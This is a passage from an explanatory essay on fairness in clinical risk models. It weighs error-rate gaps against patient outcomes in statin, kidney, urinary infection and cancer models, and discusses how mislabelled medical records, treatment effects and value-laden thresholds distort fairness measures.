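Under the firm recommendation, 3.0 million fewer adults qualify than under the old guideline. PREVENT alone would have removed 10.4 million, but the lower threshold restores 7.4 million. When the weaker recommendation is included, 20.8 million more qualify. Black adults lose the most under the firm recommendation and gain the least when the weaker one is included, probably because the old equations estimated a higher risk for them than for white adults with the same test results. But the choice of threshold matters more than the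 removal of race, because it determines whether the share of Black adults who qualify falls by 4 percentage points or rises by 6.

The firm recommendation also narrows the gap between Black and white adults in the share who take a statin or qualify for one. Under the old guideline, the shares were 47.7% of Black adults and 44.6% of white adults, and the new figures are 43.5% and 43.1%. This is progress if the goal is equal treatment rates, but Black Americans die of cardiovascular disease more often than white Americans and are less likely to take preventive statins when they qualify. Diao and colleagues fear that the gap in recommended care could widen.

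Many of the people who newly qualify have little to gain in the near term. University of Michigan's *More than half of U.S. adults now qualify for statins* (2026) describes a separate study that put the increase at 21.5 million. Most of the increase came from people with a ten-year risk below 3% but a 30-year risk above 10%. Timothy Anderson, who led the study and helped write the guideline, acknowledges that no randomised trial has followed low-risk people for 30 years. Even at ten-year risks of 3% to 5%, statins prevent fewer than two heart attacks or strokes per 100 people over ten years, according to HCPLive (2025). Someone who gives extra weight to avoiding harm to healthy people could reasonably object to the expansion, regardless of its effect on the gaps between groups.

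### Kidney function without race

The same error in estimating kidney function can help a patient in one decision and harm them in another. Doctors rarely measure directly how fast the kidneys filter blood, and usually estimate it from the patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Older equations also used race, and gave Black patients a higher estimate, meaning healthier kidneys, than other patients with the same results.

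Critics objected that this made Black patients look too healthy for specialist care or a transplant. Many hospitals responded by giving every patient the estimate a white patient would get, as Coots, Linn and colleagues explain in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*. Suppose this change lowers a Black patient's estimate by 14%. The consequences depend on what the doctor uses the estimate for. The table's cut-offs for the drug and the transplant are only examples.

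| Estimate with the race adjustment | Estimate without it | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 55 | A diagnosis of chronic kidney disease, for which the usual cut-off is 60 |
| 33 | 28 | Loss of a drug that doctors prescribe only above 30 |
| 21 | 18 | A place on a transplant list that requires 20 or less |

If the lower estimates are right, the patient in the first row gets an earlier diagnosis, and the patient in the second row avoids a drug that their kidneys can't clear safely. If the higher estimates are right, the first patient's diagnosis is a false alarm, and the second patient needlessly loses a useful drug. The patient in the last row benefits either way, because being on the transplant list can only help someone who will need a kidney.

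Coots, Linn and colleagues think the higher estimates were closer to the truth. The older equations were roughly accurate for both Black patients and others, and dropping the adjustment made Black patients look sicker than they were. The change slightly increased diagnoses of chronic kidney disease among Black adults, some of which may have been wrong.

Transplants are different because kidneys are scarce. In 2021 the average wait for a kidney from a deceased donor was five years, and more than half the people on the list could expect to die or leave it before receiving one. Listing Black patients sooner improves their chances but doesn't create more kidneys, so other patients wait longer. Coots, Linn and colleagues accept that policymakers might choose to do this in the interests of equality. But they want that choice made openly rather than through an equation that underestimates kidney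 function, because the equation also affects diagnoses and treatment.

Researchers later revised the equation to use cystatin C, a protein in the blood, instead of race. The new estimates are roughly accurate for both groups, so doctors no longer have to give up much accuracy to leave race out.

### Catheters for young children with a fever

The clearest attempt to compare an error gap with patients' outcomes concerns UTICalc, the calculator for urinary tract infections. Doctors use it for feverish children under two, who can't provide a urine sample on request. If the predicted risk is 2% or more, it recommends collecting urine with a catheter. A second formula then uses the urine test results to guide the choice about antibiotics, with a threshold of 5%.

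*A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* compares the 2018 version, which included race, with the 2022 version, which replaced race with other information. The difference in sensitivity between Black children and others fell from 0.44 to 0.14, a large improvement by the standard of equal opportunity. However, expected utility was 0.950 with both versions.

The new version recommended a catheter for about the same share of children overall, but not for the same children.

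| Change in recommendation | Black children (112) | Other children (180) |
|---|---|---|
| Gained a catheter | 27 | 8 |
| Lost a catheter | 7 | 35 |
| No change | 78 | 137 |
| Net change | +20 | −27 |

The paper doesn't report how many of the 27 Black children who gained a catheter had an infection. Using a 2% threshold means counting one missed infection as being as bad as 49 unnecessary catheters, so a single infection among the 27 would have justified all their catheters. If none of them had an infection, all 27 went through an uncomfortable procedure they didn't need.

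The researchers used expected utility to judge whether smaller gaps in error rates lead to better outcomes, but the result is hard to trust because they counted only medical bills: $900 for an emergency visit without a catheter, $1,300 for a visit with one, about $24 for the procedure and $4 for antibiotics. The calculation treats a missed infection as the cost of a second visit and a course of antibiotics. It leaves out the child's pain, the side effects of antibiotics and any lasting damage from an untreated infection.

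The researchers then converted the bills into utilities with a curve, which they adjusted until using a catheter and not using one had equal utility at a risk of 2%. Because this assumes that UTICalc's threshold is right, the analysis can't test it. The curve also appears to reduce utility according to the square of each bill's distance from $1,117.50. If so, a healthy child who has a needless catheter gets a utility of 1.000, and a healthy child who is spared one gets 0.996. Twenty more needless catheters among 112 children would then raise the group's average utility by less than 0.001, when they should lower it.

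The researchers also removed the option of giving antibiotics without a test, because it ranked highest under every version of their utility function. Few doctors would give antibiotics to every feverish toddler, so this ranking suggests that the utilities leave out something important.

The expected utilities are also calculated from each version's own predicted risks, not from what happened to the children. A version that underestimates the risk of infection in one group will therefore overestimate how well that group fares. The researchers checked calibration and repeated the analysis with corrected risks, which made little difference to the overall result. But a correction based on a few hundred children could still leave errors in a small group.

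Even if the utilities were sound, the lack of a significant difference would not show that the two versions are equally good. The researchers estimated uncertainty from repeated samples of only 100 children, few of whom would have been Black children with an infection. The difference in utility between the groups narrowed by more than half, from 0.015 to 0.007. The paper gives this change a p-value of 0.44, meaning chance could easily explain it, although the change is three times its reported standard deviation. It gives the change in the sensitivity gap, which is only twice its standard deviation, a p-value below 0.0001. These figures are hard to reconcile.

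The 2022 version of UTICalc removed race but also added information about fever and past infections, which may account for part of the smaller gap. In an earlier analysis, removing race alone also narrowed the gap and hardly changed the number of infections found. UTICalc shows how equalising sensitivity can move a burden from one group of children to another, but it provides only weak evidence about whether either group ended up healthier.

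### Missed recurrences of bowel cancer

Removing race can also widen the gap in missed cases. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) studied 4,230 patients in Southern California who had surgery for bowel cancer between 2008 and 2013. Their models predicted whether the cancer would return within three years, so that doctors could follow high-risk patients more closely. The researchers set the risk threshold at 5% because they considered a missed recurrence much worse than an unneeded test.

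The researchers compared a model without race, a model with race, and separate models for each group. The table reports net benefit as a percentage of the highest possible value, which a model would reach by finding every recurrence with no false alarms.

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,249 | 554 | 937 | 490 |
| Cancer returned within three years | 9.5% | 13.8% | 13.0% | 12.5% |
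| False negative rate, without race | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| False negative rate, with race | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
| False negative rate, separate models | 8.4% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 9.5% |
| False positive rate, without race | 69.1% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 64.4% |
| False positive rate, with race | 64.1% | 74.9% | 75.7% | 81.9% |
| Net benefit, without race | 62.7% | 72.5% | 65.2% | 65.7% |
| Net benefit, with race | 60.4% | 70.9% | 66.2% | 67.5% |
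| Net benefit, separate models | 61.1% | 71.4% | 63.8% | 63.8% |

Khor and colleagues found that a model that did not use race as a predictor missed a much larger share of recurrences in Black, Hispanic and Asian patients than in white patients. Adding race reduced missed cases in all three groups and improved calibration for Black patients. They conclude that leaving race out can make a model less fair.

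But adding race hardly changed the total number of missed cases. Multiplying each group's error rates by its size gives a rough count. Adding race prevented about one missed recurrence among Black patients, three among Hispanic patients and five among Asian patients, but caused about ten among white patients. It also led to about 100 fewer false alarms among white patients and about 170 more among the others.

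The 5% threshold means accepting up to 19 false alarms to find one more recurrence. Hispanic and Asian patients gained, because they had only about 14 or 15 extra false alarms for each extra recurrence found. Black patients had about 47, so they lost even though their false negative rate fell. White patients also lost, because they avoided only about ten false alarms for each extra recurrence missed.

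False negative rates were most similar with the separate models, differing by only about one percentage point between the highest and the lowest. The model that left race out had the widest gap, but it had a higher net benefit than the separate models in all four groups. The separate models were trained on fewer patients and missed more cases overall. For Hispanic patients, following everyone closely would have had a net benefit of 67.5%, higher than using any of the models.

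These differences are small, and the researchers give no confidence intervals for net benefit. Only about 76 Black patients had a recurrence, so one or two patients could change the result for that group. The study doesn't establish which model is best, but it is a real example of the model with the most equal false negative rates looking worse for every group.

### How little including race can matter

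Some economists and statisticians argue that doctors should use any information that improves predictions. *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, for example, concludes from a mathematical model that patients of all races are better off when doctors take race into account. In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) asked how much better off patients would be.

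Researchers took three established risk models that include race and made a version of each model without it by averaging out its effect. They then compared the decisions that the versions with and without race would lead to. One unit of net benefit is the value of treating or screening one person who has the disease or will develop it, before subtracting the drawbacks of treatment or screening.

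| | Heart disease and stroke | Breast cancer | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Statin | Preventive drug | CT scan |
| Threshold | 7.5% | 1.67% | 2% |
| Same decision with or without race | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| Net benefit without race, per 10,000 people | 388 | 11 | 158 |
| Extra net benefit from including race, per 10,000 people | 2.0 | 0.49 | 1.76 |

Predictions that left out race were clearly worse. For instance, they underestimated Black people's risk of heart disease and lung cancer and overestimated Asian people's risk of breast and lung cancer. But including race increased net benefit by no more than 17 per 10,000 in any racial or ethnic group.

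The gain is small because a wrong risk estimate matters only if it changes a decision, and most changed decisions involve people whose real risk is near the threshold. With a threshold of 7.5%, a person whose real risk is 8.5% can expect to gain only 0.01 units from a statin. If 2% of people get a different decision and each gains 0.01 on average, the total is 0.0002 per person, or 2 per 10,000, which matches the result for heart disease.

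The same reasoning applies to people who lose a statin because of PREVENT. If the threshold is right and the new risks are accurate, most of them lose little benefit. But a small increase in risk for each of several million people can add up to tens of thousands of heart attacks, which is why the 2024 projection looked so alarming.

Including race in risk predictions is more valuable when treatment is scarce. If there were only enough statins for people with a risk above 12%, about a quarter of the population studied, including race would raise net benefit among Black people by about 80 per 10,000, from 533 without it. A person just below the 12% cut-off would benefit considerably from a statin, so giving it to the wrong person is a serious mistake.

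Coots and colleagues assumed that the models that included race were correct. For heart disease they used the Pooled Cohort Equations, which overestimate risk, so their figures are only illustrative. They also assumed that treatment helps everyone with the disease equally. If early treatment helps one group more, including race could bring more benefit than they found. They did not count the possible harms of using race, such as stigma. A gain of one or two units per 10,000 people may not outweigh those harms.

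### When closing a gap helps

In trial data that Coots, Linn and colleagues analysed, screening everyone above a 2% risk of lung cancer would miss 44% of cases in Hispanic people and 10% in Black people. They calculated how to close this gap by changing only the thresholds, which would bring every group's false negative rate to about 15%.

| | Hispanic | Asian | White | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
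| False negative rate at a 2% threshold | 44% | 28% | 13% | 10% |
| Threshold for a rate of about 15% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| False alarms accepted per cancer at that threshold | 90 | 76 | 47 | 42 |

With a 2% threshold, one missed case counts as much as 49 false alarms for everyone. Equalizing false negative rates would mean scanning some Hispanic and Asian people who can expect more harm than good, and not scanning some Black and white people who can expect to benefit. Some members of every group would be worse off, and there would be more missed cases among Black people, who had the fewest. This assumes that the risk estimates are accurate and that 2% is the right threshold for everyone, but it agrees with Pfohl and colleagues' statin experiment, in which pushing the model strongly towards equal error rates reduced net benefit in every racial and ethnic group.

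The kidney equation turned out better because cystatin C gave doctors new information about the patient. Correcting an underestimated risk can also help, since people who should have been above the threshold then get treatment. In both cases, the gap may shrink, but care improves because the estimates are more accurate. A hospital can't tell from a smaller gap alone whether its predictions have improved or it has started to treat people of the same risk differently.

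A large gap in error rates is still a reason to check calibration and look for a better model. If the hospital then changes the formula, it should count the patients whose treatment changes and find out what happens to them. In the UTICalc study, that would mean reporting how many of the 77 children who gained or lost a catheter recommendation had an infection.

None of these studies compared patients' health before and after a change of formula. They calculated the effects from predicted risks, survey data or old records. With the 2026 statin guideline, researchers can now follow the people who gain or lose a recommendation and count the heart attacks, strokes and side effects in each group. Ten-year results will not be available until at least 2036.

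## Whether medical records allow the errors to be counted

To count false alarms and missed cases, researchers have to know which patients were really ill. They usually rely on medical records, which show a patient as ill only if somebody looked for the disease and recorded finding it. Researchers use this recorded outcome, called the label, both to train the model and to judge it, so a wrong label can make a correct flag look like a false alarm or hide a missed case. All four views of fairness depend on these counts, but the most damaging faults in the records differ from one view to another.

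### Disease that nobody has diagnosed

Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have a disease, but doctors have diagnosed only 50 of them. A model flags 40 of the diagnosed people, 20 of the undiagnosed people and 90 healthy people.

| | According to the records | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 50 | 100 |
| True positives | 40 | 60 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 40 |
| False positives | 110 | 90 |
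| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| Chance of disease if flagged | 27% | 40% |
| Net benefit at a 5% threshold | 0.034 | 0.055 |

The measured sensitivity is too high because 30 of the ill people the model missed have no diagnosis and so aren't counted as cases. Another 20 people whom the model flagged correctly also have no diagnosis, so they count as false positives. A hospital that trusted the records might raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, even though the model is already missing 40% of cases.

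Such gaps are common. In England, about 30% of people with type 2 diabetes or high blood pressure are undiagnosed, according to *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026).

This fault is most serious for equal opportunity, the view that missed cases should be equally common in every group. Suppose a second group of 1,000 people has 100 who are ill, and doctors have diagnosed 90 of them. The model again flags 80% of the diagnosed people and 40% of the undiagnosed ones. In the records, the false negative rate is 20% in both groups, so the model seems to satisfy equal opportunity, but the real rates are 40% in the first group and 24% in the second.

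*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) explains how a model can make such a gap worse. Developers often label untested patients as healthy, because reading thousands of patients' notes costs too much and a model trained only on tested patients might not work for untested ones. Many sepsis models, for example, take their labels from definitions based on laboratory tests. If doctors test one group less often than another at the same level of risk, the model can learn to underestimate that group's risk, and doctors who follow the model then test the group even less.

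Chang and colleagues also show that unequal testing doesn't always make a model worse at ranking patients in one group. If two groups have the same mix of characteristics, and those characteristics predict the disease equally well in both, the model will rank patients equally well in each. But its predicted risks can still be too low, because the missing diagnoses make the disease look rarer than it is.

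An experiment in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) suggests that underdiagnosis in the training data does more harm to the underdiagnosed group when a model can easily tell that group from others. Researchers relabelled a random 25% of the sick people in one group as healthy, trained models to detect disease in images, and tested them against the correct labels. When it was hard to tell a patient's group from the images, accuracy did not fall significantly, because the models could learn the right pattern from the other group. Accuracy for the mislabelled group fell more as the groups became easier to tell apart.

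Adding race to a model doesn't correct for diagnoses missing from the records. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that includes race and ethnicity but still gives inaccurate risks, because people who see a doctor less often are less likely to have a recorded diagnosis. Using it could lead to too little screening in every group, especially among racial and ethnic minorities. Pfohl and colleagues' results on statins also depend on accurate labels.

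### When cost stands in for illness

Some labels don't record illness at all. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The software, which did not use race, was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year.

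The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital from 2013 to 2015, and compared them with the patients' diagnoses, test results and costs. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same score.

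The software predicted costs well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, so checking calibration against the label would have revealed little error. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust and discrimination may all have reduced the care Black patients received.

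They then trained three new models on the same patients, changing only the label.

| Label | Black patients among the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

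Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. It also captured more of the illness but less of the spending. Doctors who could overrule the original software had corrected only a small part of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

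The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers began working with the company, unpaid, on further improvements.

The number of chronic conditions is an imperfect label too, because it leaves out undiagnosed disease. If Black patients were also less likely to have their conditions diagnosed, the true gap was larger than the study found. The sickest patients aren't necessarily the ones extra nursing would help most, although health systems generally assume they are.

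A stand-in outcome is particularly dangerous for people who want to put the worst-off group first, because it can hide which group that is. Here, low spending made the sicker group look less needy.

Adding a predictor can make a model worse if the model is trained on a stand-in for the true outcome, such as cost in place of sickness. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that developers should leave out a predictor if, after allowing for the others, it is linked to the stand-in and to the true outcome in opposite directions. Suppose people who live far from a hospital are slightly sicker than others but cost less because they rarely go. A model trained on cost would use distance to lower their scores, when it should raise them.

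### Looking harder finds more disease

Selective testing can also make a group look sicker than it is. For example, two districts of 1,000 people might each have 10 dangerous cancers and 20 harmless ones. Doctors in the richer district screen heavily and find all the dangerous cancers and 16 harmless ones. Doctors in the poorer district also find all 10 dangerous cancers, most of them after symptoms appear, but only 2 harmless ones. The records would show 26 cancers in the richer district and 12 in the poorer one, although the risk is the same.

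A model that used only where people lived would predict a risk of 2.6% in the richer district and 1.2% in the poorer one. With a 2% threshold, a hospital would invite everyone in the richer district for more screening and nobody in the poorer one. The extra scans would then find more harmless cancers, which would seem to confirm the prediction. Paulus and Kent warn of this loop for thyroid and breast cancer, which doctors diagnose more often in affluent communities partly because they search for them more intensively there.

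Thyroid cancer shows how large the distortion can be. *Evaluation of Gender Inequity in Thyroid Cancer Diagnosis* (LeClair, Bell and colleagues, 2021) found that US doctors diagnosed small papillary cancers, a common and often harmless type, 4.39 times as often in women as in men. But Healio's *Small thyroid cancers diagnosed more often for women than men* (2021) reports that autopsy studies found no significant difference between the sexes. A model trained on diagnoses would predict a much higher risk for women, though much of the difference may come from who gets a neck scan.

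Even well-known risk factors can partly reflect who gets tested. Doctors look harder for prostate cancer in men whose relatives had it, so they find more of it. PBS's *Too many cancer screens skew how we understand risk factors, study says* describes a 2016 study that concluded researchers had overestimated the risk from family history by nearly half.

This fault matters most to people who give extra weight to harming the healthy, because it hides the unneeded care they want to count. In the richer district, a model that found every recorded cancer would appear to have 26 successes, but 16 of them would be harmless cancers.

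### Treatment that changes the outcome

An accurate prediction can lead to treatment that prevents the predicted event. Suppose a model flags 100 people who each have a 20% risk of a heart attack or stroke over ten years, and all of them take a statin that cuts the risk by 27.5%, the figure Pfohl and colleagues used. About 20 of them would have had an event without the drug, but only 14 or 15 do with it. The other five or six stay well because they were flagged and treated, but in the records they look like false alarms. A more effective drug would make the model look less accurate. If doctors prescribe the drug more often in one group, that group will also seem to have more false alarms.

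The opposite can happen when doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor outlook. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the hospital decides to treat only the patients who a model predicts will live longest. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but radiotherapy works better on fast-growing ones. The table illustrates the effect with invented survival figures for 100 patients with each type of tumour.

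| | Slow-growing tumour | Fast-growing tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival when everyone is treated | 60% | 40% |
| Six-month survival without treatment | 60% | 20% |
| Survival predicted by the model | 60% | 40% |
| Survival once the hospital uses the model | 60% | 20% |

The model leads to 20 extra deaths within six months, yet its AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because withholding treatment has widened the gap between the two kinds of patient. The AUC, the usual measure of how well a model ranks patients, is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor has a better score than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was working well.

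Checking calibration would reveal the change in this case, because the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours but only 20% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a more general result for a simplified setting in which doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. If a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then using it has neither helped nor harmed patients, because treatment either stayed the same or changed only for patients to whom it makes no difference.

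A model that harms patients can look well calibrated if the hospital checks it only after adopting it. Suppose a model gives some intensive care patients a 90% risk of death, when only 50% would die with full treatment. If doctors stop treatment because of the prediction and 90% die, the predicted risk matches the observed one. Paulus and Kent describe how developers could create such a model by accident if they combine records from many hospitals. Patients typical of the hospitals that stop treatment sooner, or provide worse care, will get higher predicted risks. Doctors elsewhere may then stop treating such patients earlier too.

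Monitoring can also lead a hospital to abandon a useful model. A model's accuracy may fall after its introduction because doctors are preventing the outcomes it predicts.

Treatment effects matter most for the view based on expected benefit. Its threshold rule compares what would happen to a patient with and without treatment, but the patient's record contains only one of these outcomes.

### Small groups

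Even perfect records can leave too few patients to compare. If a model misses 4 of the 20 sick people in a group, its measured false negative rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 6% to 44%. With 400 missed among 2,000, the interval is about 18% to 22%. But a larger sample doesn't correct wrong labels. In the first example, records from a million similar people would give a very precise but incorrect sensitivity of 80%.

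Matos and colleagues point out that comparing people by race, sex and age together produces very small groups, even in large datasets. Looking at each characteristic separately avoids this problem but can hide harm to a more specific group, such as older Black women.

The rule of helping the worst-off group first is especially sensitive to chance. Suppose a model misses 20% of cases in each of ten groups, and a hospital has records of 20 sick people per group. By chance alone, the model will typically appear to miss about a third of the cases in the group with the worst result. The hospital might then lower the threshold for that group to correct a gap that doesn't exist, which would give its members more false alarms.

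### Correcting the counts

The simplest way for hospitals to improve on the recorded labels is chart review, in which clinicians read a sample of patients' full notes instead of relying on billing codes or test results. This can catch diagnoses that were miscoded or left out of the coded record, but it can't reveal a disease that nobody looked for.

That requires the hospital to test some of the people it would normally leave alone. In the first example, 840 people have neither a flag nor a diagnosis, and 30 of them are ill. Testing a random 200 would find about 7 cases, which suggests about 29 among all 840, though the real number could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 60. If the hospital also tested everyone the model flagged, it could conclude that the sensitivity was between about 46% and 73%. This range is wide, but it rules out the 80% calculated from the records. Random testing is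 much easier to justify with a blood test than with a biopsy, and it will find harmless as well as dangerous disease.

Researchers who can't test anyone can still calculate limits on the model's sensitivity. Suppose a national survey suggests that 100 of the 1,000 people are ill, but nobody knows who the 50 undiagnosed ones are. The model's sensitivity is 40% if it flagged none of them and 90% if it flagged them all. When the ranges for two groups overlap heavily, a difference between their measured rates is weak evidence of which group the model serves better.

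Statistical corrections can narrow the range, but only by adding assumptions. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021) describes a way to compare how common a condition is in two groups when staff often fail to record it. It treats the recorded rate among patients with given symptoms as the product of two numbers:

recorded rate = chance of the condition given the symptoms × the group's chance of a diagnosis if they have it

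Suppose that, among patients with the same injuries, staff record partner violence for 8% in one group and 4% in the other. If the same injuries mean the same chance of violence in both groups, staff are recognising half as large a share of cases in the second group as in the first. So if 2% of all patients in each group have a recorded diagnosis, violence is twice as common in the second. The method gives this ratio but not the number of cases. It also assumes that every recorded diagnosis is correct and that, within a group, staff are equally likely to recognise every case. It would be unreliable for comparing heart attacks in women and men, for example, because their symptoms can differ.

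Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tried to correct the labels used to predict chronic kidney disease in the records of 123,460 people in UK Biobank. The disease causes no symptoms early on and often goes unnoticed without a urine test. The odds of having this test in a given six months were about ten times as high for people with diabetes as for those without it, and about 30% lower for women than for men. The researchers used the test results and the stage at which doctors diagnosed the disease to estimate who would have been diagnosed if testing had matched that of a well-monitored reference group.

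By this estimate, people without diabetes had 55% more kidney disease than an ordinary model predicted. A model trained on the corrected labels was off by only 1%. But the researchers judged it against outcomes that their own method had filled in, so the close match is weak evidence that the correction works. Their simulations are more informative because they knew the true outcomes. The correction worked almost perfectly when its assumptions held. But when the simulated test missed 10% of early cases and 5% of late ones, the underdiagnosed group had 20% more disease than the corrected model predicted and 33% more than the ordinary model predicted.

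Another option is to choose an outcome that depends less on who gets tested. For cancer, *Screening and Surveillance Bias in Cancer* (Tancredi, Cullati and Chiolero, 2023) recommends deaths or advanced cases. US diagnoses of prostate cancer rose sharply in the early 1990s, when PSA testing spread, and fell after a 2012 recommendation against routine screening, but deaths did not follow the same pattern. However, deaths are much rarer than diagnoses, so small groups are even harder to compare. Deaths also depend on treatment, so a group with no more disease than another might have more deaths because its care is worse.

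Matos and colleagues advise researchers who can't trust the labels at all to use the few fairness measures that don't require them.

### Trials of what happens to patients

A randomised trial avoids much of this difficulty because nobody has to decide which flags were false. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving the model to randomly chosen clinicians and comparing their patients' health with that of other clinicians' patients. Comparing a hospital before and after it adopts a model is less reliable, because other treatments and policies may have changed at the same time.

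The choice of outcome still matters in a trial. If sepsis alerts lead doctors to order more tests, recorded sepsis may rise in the group with alerts even if no more patients have it. Using deaths as the outcome avoids this problem. A trial large enough to detect an average benefit may also be too small to show that one subgroup of patients was harmed.

Such trials are very rare. Lunde (2026) reviewed all 1,357 AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by December 5, 2025. Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated just 3 on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Most of the studies were observational, and many left out vulnerable patients or reported few results for separate groups. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a 2025 review of models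 already in use, found no randomised trials in everyday practice that measured patients' care or health.

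## Who should set the exchange rate, and whether one rate fits everyone

The exchange rate is the number of false alarms worth accepting to catch one more case. It depends on how bad someone considers each error, so trials can't determine it, although they can show what happens to patients when doctors use a model. Patients, doctors, insurers and software developers may each choose a different rate, and each bears a different share of the consequences.

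### Why a threshold is a value judgement

Philosophers use the term inductive risk for the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this risk forces scientists to make value judgements. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, a scientist should want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

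Critics answered that scientists need only report how probable a hypothesis is and can leave the decision to others. A risk model seems to work this way, since it estimates a patient's risk at 4% and a doctor decides whether that justifies a drug. Rudner replied that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that this probability is correct, which takes the same kind of judgement. His reply has limited force here, because although developers must decide whether their predictions are accurate enough to publish, they can do that without deciding whether a 4% risk justifies a drug. But developers who sell software that turns the risk into an alert have made that decision too.

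In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) gives a better reason why developers can't leave all the value judgements to users. Scientists risk error long before they reach a conclusion, when they choose methods, classify data and interpret results. Her example is research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer in laboratory animals. A stricter standard of statistical significance produces fewer false positives but more false negatives, and only a larger or better study can reduce both. The philosopher Ernan McMullin had argued that the people who apply the science should weigh the consequences of error. Douglas replies that they can't weigh risks they never hear about, and that people treat scientists' statements as authoritative.

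Medical data contain similar hidden choices. *Epistemic Risks in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* discusses the Gleason score, which pathologists use to grade how abnormal a tumour's cells look. A pathologist who hesitates between two grades risks either alarming a man unnecessarily or underrating his cancer. A model trained on these grades will reproduce the pathologists' choices, and a doctor who later adjusts its threshold may not know about them. Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, applies the same reasoning to the design of machine-learning systems in general.

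Some developers set an exchange rate without noticing. Russell (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems*, points out that common programming tools weight both errors equally unless the user changes the setting, and that keeping the default is also a value judgement. Equal weights set the exchange rate at one false alarm per missed case. This implies a threshold of 50%, which would be far too high for sepsis or cancer.

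The popular tool scikit-learn also has a "balanced" setting that weights each outcome by its rarity. If 5% of patients have a disease, this setting makes one missed case count as much as 19 false alarms, and if 1% have it, as much as 99. A rare but mild condition would therefore get a much higher exchange rate than a common and deadly one. The setting may help a computer learn from unbalanced data, but it doesn't provide a reason for treating patients.

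### What patients say when asked

If the exchange rate depends on values, patients are the obvious people to ask. Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues (2000), in *US women's attitudes to false positive mammography results*, surveyed 479 American women with no history of breast cancer. Sixty-three percent said they would tolerate 500 or more false positives for each life saved, and 37% would tolerate 10,000 or more. The researchers estimated the actual number at 30 to 200. Women who had already had a false positive were just as tolerant, so inexperience doesn't explain the answers.

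These figures are false positives per life saved, whereas a model's exchange rate is false positives per case found. Suppose finding ten breast cancers saves one life. Accepting 500 false positives per life then means accepting 50 per cancer, which corresponds to a threshold of about 2%. Accepting 10,000 per life corresponds to a threshold of 0.1%. The women were judging false positives that lead to a biopsy, so a doctor who took the 10,000 figure literally would recommend a biopsy to a woman with a 1 in 1,000 chance of cancer. Many of the women probably meant that saving a life matters far more than avoiding a false alarm, without having a particular ratio in mind.

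The women felt differently about overdiagnosis than about false positives. Only 7% knew that some breast cancers grow too slowly to affect a woman's health. After reading about ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never spread, 60% wanted to take it into account when deciding about screening, compared with 38% for false positives. Almost all the women were white, and they were richer and better educated than average, so the survey can't show whether other groups would accept the same trade-off.

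Van den Bruel, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *People’s willingness to accept overdetection in cancer screening*, asked 1,000 people in the UK how many cases of overdiagnosis they would accept. For each cancer, respondents considered a programme that prevented one death per 1,000 people screened and another that prevented five. The table gives the median answers, with the number per death prevented in brackets.

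| Overdiagnosed people accepted per 1,000 screened | One death prevented | Five deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Women, breast cancer | 150 (150) | 314 (63) |
| Women, bowel cancer | 120 (120) | 231 (46) |
| Men, prostate cancer | 126 (126) | 231 (46) |
| Men, bowel cancer | 112 (112) | 199 (40) |

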